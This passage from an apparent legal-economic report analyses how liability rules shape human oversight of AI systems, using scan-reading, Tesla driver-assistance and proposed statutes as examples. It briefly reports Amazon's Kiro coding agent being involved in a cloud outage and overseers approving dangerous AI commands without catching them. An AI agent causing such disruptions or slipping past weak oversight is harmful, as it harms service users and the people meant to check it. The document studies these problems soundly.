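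The developer's share should arguably rise when the overseer gets better, because the errors that an effective overseer still misses are mostly ones that no careful person would catch, and the overseer is not at fault for those. Suppose the last $200 of harm comes entirely from such errors. The developer then pays that $200 with either overseer. With the token overseer, it also pays 33% of the $500 of harm from errors that a careful person would have caught, for a total of $365. The token overseer now shifts $335 away from the developer instead of $469, but replacing them with an effective one still saves the developer only $165.

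Effective overseers usually cost more because they need time, training and feedback, but the developer seldom pays for these directly. A hospital pays its own radiologists, and many AI agents ask the customer for approval as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that such requests blur the line between user and overseer. The developer can display an approval request at almost no cost, but designing one that helps the customer judge the action takes real work.

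Some improvements cost so little that even a developer who bears only 30% of the fault should make them. One example is the 25-cent feature that hides the AI's reading until the radiologist has recorded a view. If the developer leaves it out, the reason is more likely that hospitals do not want to buy a system that slows their radiologists down than that the developer bears only part of the fault.

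The result also depends heavily on the assumption that every victim sues. If only one victim in ten recovers anything, the developer's saving from the effective overseer falls from $165 to $16.50. Even a developer liable for the whole loss would save only $50 by preventing $500 of harm. Weak oversight can therefore be profitable without anyone shifting blame, because most victims never bring a claim.

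### Who employs the overseer and who can pay

The $165 saving assumes several liability and an overseer from outside the developer's company. Other arrangements give different results:

| Arrangement | Developer pays with token overseer | Developer pays with effective overseer | Saving from the better overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, outside overseer | $231 | $66 | $165 |
| Developer employs the overseer | $700 | $200 | $500 |
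| Joint and several liability, overseer cannot pay | $700 | $200 | $500 |
| Joint and several liability, overseer or employer can pay | $231 | $66 | $165 |
| Customer indemnifies the developer | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A developer that employs the overseer pays both shares, so it gains the full $500 from better oversight. Joint and several liability has the same effect only if the overseer cannot pay damages. If the overseer's employer can pay, the developer recovers 67% of the damages through contribution, and its incentive is as weak as before. Under this rule, a developer therefore has more reason to improve oversight by a freelancer with no assets than by a radiologist whose hospital can pay.

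That is less perverse than it sounds, because the rich hospital has its own reason to improve the checking. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier found in 2005 that when users are too poor to pay for the harm they cause, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall can be the best available rule.

Punitive damages could close the gap, but only if they were common. In *Benavides*, they were about 1.55 times the victims' compensatory damages. If juries awarded punitive damages at that ratio only when the overseer was a token one, they would have to do so for about 31% of the errors that overseer missed before the developer gained the full $500 from the improvement. Juries award punitive damages much less often than that, although the fear of one enormous award may influence a company more than the average cost would suggest.

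### Whether customers will pay for better oversight

The table leaves out the price of the system. If a hospital has to pay the other 67% of the damages, it expects to lose $469 per decision with a token overseer and $134 with an effective one. It should therefore be willing to pay $335 more per decision for a system that makes effective oversight possible. The developer would receive that $335 and save $165 in damages, gaining the full $500. A developer gains nothing by shifting blame to a well-informed customer, because the customer pays less for the system.

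*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a single manufacturer that chooses an AI's accuracy and price. A user then decides whether to buy its predictions and how much effort to put into judgment, and a bad decision injures a stranger. The model assumes that both the manufacturer and the user can afford to pay damages. If users know how accurate the AI is, the best rule makes them liable for all damages. They then take the right amount of care, and the manufacturer chooses the right accuracy because every reduction in expected damages raises the price it can charge.

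The result changes if users overestimate the AI. A user who thinks a system with 90% accuracy has 95% accuracy sees only half the real benefit of careful judgment, and making that user fully liable does not correct the mistake. The manufacturer also designs for what users believe. It makes the AI more accurate than is worthwhile if users exaggerate the value of each improvement, and not accurate enough if they underrate it.

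Giving the manufacturer part of the liability can then help, but Obidzinski and Oytana do not find that it always does. It weakens the user's incentive to take care, which was already too weak. It can still work if, for example, the manufacturer responds by making the AI *less* accurate, which leads users to put in more effort. They also note that a monopolist has no reason to correct its customers' excessive trust, while a company with competitors might point out the weaknesses of rival products.

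In this model, the user puts effort into deciding whether to act on a prediction, not into checking whether it is right. A doctor, for example, would accept the AI's diagnosis and then consider whether a treatment will help a patient who has that disease. The result about prices also applies to a radiologist who checks an AI's readings, but the details may not.

A hospital may also be unable to find out how accurate a system is. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume that only the developer knows how much it has invested in accuracy. If the operator is liable, the developer then invests nothing in improving on freely available technology, because it cannot charge for an improvement that buyers cannot see. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest but gives the operator less reason to check. They conclude that operator liability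 is worthwhile only when it leads to checking that makes a real difference.

Under their formulas, that condition can be narrow. Suppose a risky option would earn a professional $10,000 but has a 30% chance of injuring a third party, at a cost of $100,000. An AI recommends for or against it, and when the AI is unreliable, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. Checking costs $500 and exposes 60% of the unreliable recommendations. A professional who is fully liable, but has no reputation at stake, will check a favourable recommendation only if the AI is reliable between about 39% and 94% of the time. Below that range, the professional avoids the risky option anyway. Above it, the professional follows the AI without checking, because the chance of finding a mistake is too small to justify $500. If the developer is liable instead, the same professional never checks.

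Weak oversight may be reasonable when a system is very accurate, because the burden of more checking can outweigh the harm it prevents. In that case, the better rule is probably to make the developer liable. De Chiara and colleagues also find that when people get better at supervising an AI, the developer may respond by making it less accurate.

A developer with good oversight could try to prove it to customers. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that nobody can judge the ability to oversee an AI from its output, and that this ability decays when the AI works well. On this view, the only convincing proof is a promise to pay if the oversight fails, because a company with weak oversight could not afford to make it. But English courts enforce such a promise only if the sum is proportionate to a legitimate interest, so contract law may limit how much a developer can usefully promise.

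#### When users do not expect to lose attention

Customers can also misjudge themselves. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) gives a numerical example of a system that sometimes needs a person to step in. The manufacturer can build a low-autonomy version, which leaves 60% of situations to the user, or a high-autonomy one, which leaves 20%. People pay less attention when the system needs them less, so each intervention does more harm in the high-autonomy version. Each intervention also takes effort from the user, counted as a loss of 40.

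| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Situations left to the user | 60% | 20% |
| Expected harm per intervention | 20 | 30 |
| Development cost | 5 | 25 |
| Total cost to society | 41 | 39 |
| Manufacturer's profit if the user is liable | 11 | 7 |
| Manufacturer's profit if the manufacturer is liable | −1 | 1 |

High autonomy is better for society, but a manufacturer that pays no damages earns more by leaving most of the work to an inattentive user. A quarter of the users do not foresee their own inattention, so they will not pay extra to avoid the harm it causes. The profits in the table assume a price low enough to sell to these users too. If the manufacturer is liable for the harm, it chooses high autonomy instead.

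Of these models, this one comes closest to the charge that developers profit from weak overseers. The manufacturer need not intend to shift blame, because the cheaper product is more profitable anyway. But liability has a drawback here too, because a liable manufacturer can raise its profit from 1 to 2 by charging more and selling only to users who know their limits. The other quarter of users then go without the system and cause more harm than they would with it.

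The numbers are invented, and the example depends on the machine being better than the person. In another model, from *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) find that setting liability above the actual harm can reduce excessive product autonomy and leave society better off, even if it discourages research. That gives some support to punitive damages, but the two models together suggest that there is no general rule for whether developers leave people too much or too little to do.

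#### Control without accountability

The models above treat the overseer's power to prevent harm as fixed, but the developer partly decides it. Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) build a non-mathematical theory around this point in *Taming artificial intelligence*, arguing that risks fall when the people who control an AI system are also accountable for it. If someone in control passes accountability to someone without control, the newly accountable person has a reason to prevent harm but no power to do so, and the person in control has less reason to prevent it.

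Grote and colleagues also cite research showing that accountability reduces people's biases only if they understand those biases. This counts against trying to improve oversight by threatening overseers with liability. Raising damages will not help a radiologist find more bleeds if they don't know which ones they are missing.

Grote and colleagues propose that developers, users and managers negotiate control and accountability together throughout the system's life. This could work well between a hospital and a developer that expect to do business for years. But the patient takes no part in the negotiation, and Grote and colleagues consider the interests of people like the patient only indirectly. The hospital and developer could also agree on terms that suit them both but leave a contractor radiologist with a liability too large to pay.

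### What companies have done

Some evidence from older technology suggests that developers respond to liability, including liability that falls on their customers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that when American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices. The likely reason is that doctors who face fewer claims are less willing to pay for technology that helps them avoid mistakes. This supports the idea that a hospital's liability can affect developers by changing what the hospital will buy. However, the study counted patents, so it does not show whether developers made anything easier to oversee.

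Tesla is the clearest recent example of a developer seeking customers who may be poor overseers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Musk promotes the company's driving software as safer mobility for older people, while the fine print requires the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road. Landymore (2026) reports in *Elderly People Who Can’t Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas* that a Tesla account endorsed a video of a 71-year-old owner who says "My eyes are getting bad". The manuals still require a driver who is ready to take over at any moment. Rose (2026) reports in *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* that some older drivers use the system to stay on the road longer, and that some safety experts thought Tesla might be overselling it.

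Some of the people who most want the system are probably among the least able to supervise it. If a driver with failing eyesight hits a pedestrian, Tesla can point to the driver's duty to watch the road, and a jury may put most of the fault on the driver, even though they could never have supervised the system well.

Tesla's marketing is weak evidence that the company wants drivers to absorb blame, because the desire to sell more cars is enough to explain it. It would also be a poor way to shift blame, because it gives an injured pedestrian's lawyer evidence that Tesla knew its drivers might be unable to supervise. Musk could also be right about safety. An 89-year-old who supervises badly may still be safer with the software than driving without it. Nobody has good data on this. Johnathon Ehsani, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins, said "We know nothing" about how people use these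 cars.

Landymore reports that Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving" after California's motor vehicle department sued it over misleading advertising. The regulator wanted to protect drivers, but the label that resulted now helps Tesla blame them when they are inattentive.

Companies sometimes blame a user even when doing so saves them no damages. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in an interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services. Amazon called it user error because the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The engineer was Amazon's own employee, and Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so protecting the product's reputation explains Amazon's response better than tort law does.

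When sued, developers such as Tesla and Workday have used overseers in their defence. This shows that an overseer can be useful in court, but not why the company gave a person that role years earlier. Better evidence of intent would be an internal document in which a developer compared two designs, found that one helped people catch more errors, and rejected it because the other left the user with more of the liability.

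Uber and Tesla both tightened their monitoring of drivers after fatal crashes. Both faced investigations and bad publicity as well as the risk of damages, so it is hard to say how much liability contributed. General Motors launched Super Cruise in 2017 with a camera that tracks the driver's attention. Tesla was subject to the same liability rules, which suggests that those rules leave developers plenty of choice in how they monitor drivers. No study appears to have compared developers' spending on driver monitoring before and after a verdict.

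Developers have also taken on their users' liability. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers whom copyright owners sued over material its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues think such a promise can attract customers and also commit Microsoft to preventing infringement, since it now bears the cost. Copyright claims are different from injuries, but the promise shows that accepting blame can be worth more to a developer than shifting it to users.

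### Other explanations for weak oversight

The law sometimes requires a human overseer whether or not one is useful. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to provide for human oversight of high-risk systems, though Gaube and colleagues warn that effective oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings. A developer can also do its own part properly and still end up with weak oversight because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the deployer controls many of the causes of automation bias.

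Europe offers a partial test of the incentive argument. Under its product liability rules, an overseer's carelessness does not reduce what the maker of a defective system owes an injured bystander. If American liability rules were the main cause of weak oversight, the same developer should do more to help overseers in Europe than in states with several liability. The comparison would be imperfect, because the AI Act will eventually require better design for oversight and a developer can still seek contribution from the overseer's employer. But if the European and American versions of a system were identical, the incentive argument would look much weaker.

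Many overseers exist because the technology is limited. A driver-assistance system that cannot handle every road needs a driver, even if people monitor machines badly. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that human review becomes impractical when AI agents make hundreds of decisions across a network, and that companies have strong economic reasons to stop paying supervisors altogether.

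That pressure counts against the idea that developers want to keep people in place to take the blame. A company with one reviewer for 400 decisions a day may be phasing out human review. Cost can also explain some weak oversight that blame-shifting can't. Uber employed its safety drivers, so by the table's logic it had good reason to make them effective, yet it removed the second person from each car.

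Managers may also sincerely believe that human review works. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of accountability in automated aviation, finds that people kept focusing on human responsibility even as machines replaced human action. A manager who thinks this way will naturally add a person and assume that the person is in control. The belief is hard to correct from experience because overseers usually don't report the errors they miss.

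A company's claim that it sincerely believed in human oversight becomes less plausible once it has measured how its overseers perform. After Anthropic found that people blocked few dangerous commands, it replaced most human approvals with an automated classifier by default. The change also made the product more convenient, so it does not prove good motives, but a company that wanted users to take the blame would have had a reason to keep asking for their approval. A developer that finds a similar failure rate and still presents human approval as its main safeguard can no longer say that it thought the approvals worked.

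## Proposed rules that tie liability to real control

The developer of an AI system can owe less in damages because a person was overseeing the system, even if that person had no time to check its work. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to stop this, mostly by making liability depend on what each party could have done to prevent the harm. None of these proposals is law in the United States, though some rules enacted elsewhere, such as Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge, have similar aims.

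### A computer driver with a duty of care

*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) contains a draft statute that would create a legal fiction called the "computer driver". The computer driver would be negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person would in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would be liable for that negligence. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Koopman (2023) stresses that the standard is a reasonable driver rather than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

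This would make many claims much easier to prove. If an automated car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist would only have to show what the car did, as in a claim against a human driver. In a product liability claim, the expert evidence could easily cost more than a minor injury claim is worth. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that product liability should be a last resort.

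It is harder to decide when a person who shares the driving becomes responsible. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, divide driving into testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional modes. In the supervisory mode, the car steers itself but relies on a person for some of its safety. AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone* reports Koopman's conditions for moving the duty of care between the two:

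- The computer driver has the duty of care while it is steering.
- The duty can return to the person if the computer asks them to take over, or if they ignore a warning from the system that monitors their attention.
- In both cases, the person gets ten seconds to regain control before the duty passes to them.

The draft statute provides that, as a matter of law, the person cannot be contributorily negligent or comparatively at fault during a set part of the handover. Koopman adds that the car must monitor its driver effectively, and that the driver must intervene whenever they could reasonably be expected to know to do so.

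Suppose a Level 3 car, whose driver is allowed to read while the car drives itself, hands over control at 65 miles an hour, two seconds before it hits a stalled truck. The driver's loss is $1 million. In most states, he would recover nothing if a jury put 67% of the fault on him. Under Widen and Koopman's rules, his share of the fault would be zero, and the carmaker would owe the full $1 million if an attentive person would have stopped in time. To pass the duty to the driver before impact, the car would have to ask for help about 950 feet from the truck. If its sensors can't detect the truck from that far away, the carmaker would need to make the car able to deal with the truck by itself.

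The ten seconds match a United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping systems. Mercedes' Drive Pilot already works similarly. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, it brings the car to a controlled stop if the driver has not responded within ten seconds, and it can still steer or brake to avoid a crash while it waits.

Any fixed handover period will sometimes be wrong. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (JURIST, 2023), Widen and Koopman themselves ask what should happen if a car hands over control in a position from which nobody could recover. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a person may need tens of seconds to respond to a complex situation. But when the ten seconds end, the driver only takes on a duty of care, and a driver who then does everything a careful person could has not breached it. The computer driver may still have been negligent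 in getting the car into that position.

Under the proposed rules, the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* would not have had to prove that Autopilot was defective, because a careful driver does not steer through a stop sign at 62 miles an hour. Tesla could still have argued that George McGee knew he had to intervene. The main question at trial would then have been whether Tesla's monitoring was effective, and McGee's 23 lockouts suggest that it was not.

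Widen and Koopman write about vehicles, but a court could adapt their approach to the scan case. If a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed, the developer would be liable for the AI's miss, and the human radiologist would share responsibility only if the arrangement gave them a real chance to catch it. It would be hard to show they had that chance if the software accepts a signature four seconds after the scan opens. The developer could fairly reply that it can't hire more radiologists for the hospital, so the rule would also need to hold the hospital responsible for the workload.

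### What the person is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers who require a human in the loop should first specify the person's role. The person might correct errors, take over in an emergency, slow decisions down, explain them to the people affected, or take responsibility when something goes wrong. What the person needs depends on the role. A radiologist who corrects errors needs time for each scan, one who takes over when the software fails needs regular practice at reading scans unaided, and one who only explains results to patients may need neither.

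In the scan case, a court would first ask what job the hospital gave the radiologist. If the job was to catch missed bleeds, the court would ask whether 400 scans a shift left enough time to do it. If the job was only to pass the AI's results to other doctors, the court would have little reason to treat the radiologist's signature as a promise that the scan was clear.

A developer could easily respond by writing "must detect all errors" into every manual, so the description has to come with a test of whether people can do the job. An ambitious description then becomes a risk for the developer, because it shows how much the developer was relying on a person it did not equip.

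Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that companies can use the person in the loop as a "liability shield" that keeps courts from examining whether the technology itself is safe. Contracts add to this protection by making customers supervise systems they cannot understand. Tschider would move liability to the people outside the loop, who select the data and who design, train and test the system. The proposed statute would regulate design, testing, governance and later reviews, and would create a private right to sue.

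Under such a statute, the patient could claim that the developer never tested its scan reader with tired radiologists working at speed. The radiologist's signature would not excuse that failure. But some harm does come from the people and hospitals using the system. A developer may test thoroughly, recommend 80 scans a shift and then sell to a hospital that assigns 400. Tschider's central point still holds if the statute only stops developers from using the signature to excuse bad design, and lets the patient sue a careless hospital or radiologist as well. European product liability law already does something similar for injured bystanders.

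### Judging the person and the machine as one system

Robertson argues that courts should treat the driver and the automation as one collaborative system when they allocate liability. The argument opens with a message from a video Tesla published in 2016: "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Reliable software makes people slower to step in, so the two together can perform worse than their separate strengths suggest, even though boredom doesn't affect software and people are better at handling surprises.

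In the earlier scan-reader example, hurried radiologists caught three of the ten bleeds that the AI had wrongly cleared and missed the other seven. A 25-cent design change would have let them catch two of those seven. A jury would see this only if it looked at the whole arrangement and not just at the radiologists.

Examining the system does not show what percentage of the blame each party bears, and a system cannot pay damages. Robertson's answer draws on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For those two bleeds, that party is the developer. For a bleed that a radiologist missed because nobody had opened the scan, it is probably the radiologist.

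Robertson expected carmakers to bear primary liability when drivers cannot retake control in time, perhaps reduced for the driver's fault. The *Benavides* jury instead put most of the blame on the driver and a smaller share on the carmaker. This is only one verdict, and the driver was reaching for his phone, but it suggests that jurors will not judge the system as a whole unless a judge tells them to.

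Two of Robertson's other recommendations bear on control. Robertson wants courts to take account of regular software updates, which let a carmaker change a car's behaviour long after selling it. A company that can send a fix overnight will struggle to argue that its role ended at the sale. Robertson also wants customers to bring fraud and warranty claims when a company exaggerates what its system can do. These claims are smaller than a wrongful death suit, but they can make a company pay for a misleading name or advertisement before anyone is hurt.

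### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule for general-purpose AI models but make the developer's fault easier to prove in some cases. Under the malfunction doctrine in product liability, if a new car's steering fails on an ordinary drive, a jury may infer a defect even if nobody can identify the faulty part. Ramakrishnan would bring a similar rule into negligence for AI behaviour that closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, such as an agent emptying a customer's bank account, and for behaviour that clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. In either case, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

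If the hospital's scan reader ran on a general-purpose model and marked a scan with a large, obvious bleed as clear, the patient could use this rule against the developer without having to explain why the model failed. Missing a faint bleed would probably not qualify, since nobody can legitimately expect a scan reader to find everything.

The developer would again reply that its instructions require a radiologist to check every reading. If courts accepted that argument, having a human in the loop would defeat the new doctrine, just as it weakens the old ones. Courts could avoid this by asking what a careful buyer would expect of the model's own output. Even a buyer who had been warned that the tool makes mistakes would not expect one that a medical student would not make.

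Ramakrishnan also points out that, under every proposal here, the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems. A company that measures how often people approve dangerous actions, as Anthropic did, creates strong evidence for future plaintiffs to use against it. The malfunction rule slightly reduces the advantage of staying ignorant, because a plaintiff with a flagrant failure can reach a jury without the company's files. Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule can solve the problem and calls for regulation under which a government body or neutral experts ensure that developers look for these risks.

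### One enterprise for everyone involved

In *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2021), Benny Chan proposes treating the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer as a single enterprise that is strictly liable for harm from a clinical AI system. The patient would not have to prove that any of them was careless. This is the only one of the six proposals that clearly compensates a patient whose bleed was too faint for a careful radiologist to see.

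Workers' compensation is a precedent for replacing fault on this scale. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* argues that it replaced an inadequate tort remedy and both promotes safety and compensates injuries better than tort law did.

But common enterprise liability depends on group membership rather than control. If the three members split every loss equally, a radiologist with no say over the software or the workload would owe $333,333 of a $1 million loss. An equal split also weakens each member's incentive to pay for prevention. Suppose a $200,000 redesign would prevent two injuries costing $400,000 in total. The developer's share of those losses would be only about $133,000, so it would not pay for the redesign alone.

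The other members, who get the rest of the savings, could pay the developer to make the change. But a contractor radiologist has little power to negotiate, so a fair rule would need to cap the radiologist's share or assign it to the hospital.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | When the victim can recover | Developer's incentive | Overseer's incentive | What the victim has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
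| Widen and Koopman | A careful driver would have avoided the crash | Strong while the computer has the duty | Must act after fair warning, or on a danger they would know about | How the car drove, and who had the duty |
| Crootof, Kaminski and Price | As under existing law | Give people a job they can do | Clearer duties | The role, and whether it was workable |
| Tschider | The developer broke a design or testing duty | Strong | Weak unless negligence claims remain | What the developer did before the sale |
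| Robertson | As now, but with more fault likely to fall on the developer | Depends on the jury's percentages | Keeps a share of fault | How people really use the system |
| Ramakrishnan | As now, plus flagrant failures | Strongest for flagrant failures | Little changed | The failure itself, if it was flagrant |
| Chan | Clinical AI caused the injury | Shared with the hospital and doctor | Shared with the hospital and developer | Causation and harm |

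Widen and Koopman's rules probably come closest to matching liability with control, but they depend on a clear moment when control passes, which is usually missing in hospitals, unlike in cars. For the scan reader, Robertson's approach combined with a test of the radiologist's role would fit better. The patient would still have to gather expensive evidence, and would get no compensation if the bleed was too faint for anyone to find.

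### Whether overseers would stop paying attention

A driver who cannot be at fault for ten seconds, or a radiologist whose share of the liability falls on someone else, may have less reason to be careful. With cars, the effect is probably small, because many drivers already look away even though they risk their own lives. Koopman gives the example of a car that has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs in a row. Hardly anyone will be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth, and a threat of liability won't restore the habit of checking.

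Koopman would have the car manage the driver's attention directly. It should detect when the driver looks away, sound an alert, drive more cautiously and, if the driver still isn't watching, stop somewhere safe. The driver would then face a consequence within seconds rather than in a lawsuit months after the crash. Some drivers will cheat, for instance by hanging a weight on the steering wheel or holding a phone where the camera will register them as watching the road. Koopman wants manufacturers to make reasonable efforts against foreseeable cheating, but a driver who deliberately fools the monitor should keep a large share of the fault.

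The worry is more serious for radiologists, who are in no physical danger from a missed bleed. In Liel and Zalmanson's experiment, people followed an AI's wrong advice less often after hearing that the work was important, so stakes can make some difference. That is a good reason to keep radiologists liable for signing scans they never opened, but a weak reason to hold them liable for lapses that anyone would have in the seventh hour of a 400-scan shift.

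### Whether more liability would delay safer products

Carmakers object that these rules would punish them for making roads safer. Marchant (2020) explains that automated cars may cause fewer accidents in total, but manufacturers would pay for many of them, whereas drivers pay for accidents today. Manufacturers' liability could therefore rise as deaths fall.

Suppose 10,000 ordinary cars cause $10 million a year in injuries to other people, or $1,000 a car, and automated cars would cut that to $400 a car. If the manufacturer has to pay for all of that harm, it must charge each owner an extra $400 a year. When drivers' insurance covers all the harm they cause, an owner who switches saves $1,000 in premiums and gladly pays the $400. But many drivers carry too little insurance. If their policies pay only $300 a car, switching saves the owner $300 but adds $400, so a product that would prevent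 $6 million of harm a year may not sell.

The objection is therefore sound in some markets, and it is strongest against strict liability such as Chan's. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to outsiders. Under Widen and Koopman's rules, the manufacturer would pay only for crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. If those crashes cost $100 a car, the owner would still be better off. Requiring ordinary drivers to carry more insurance would also remove the distortion, without reducing compensation for people injured by automated cars.

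Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* treats the threat as less serious, noting that product liability law has adapted to new technology many times. In July 2023, Koopman told Congress that no independently vetted data showed automated driving features improving safety. That claim now looks outdated for driverless taxis. Waymo's taxis have since driven more than 100 million miles and had far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers.

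It has held up better for cars that need a supervisor. Koopman credited safety gains to features such as automatic emergency braking and called automated steering a convenience. If he is right, a carmaker could delay automated steering until it can monitor drivers properly, and few people would die because of the delay, as long as it kept selling automatic emergency braking. Its customers would lose some comfort.
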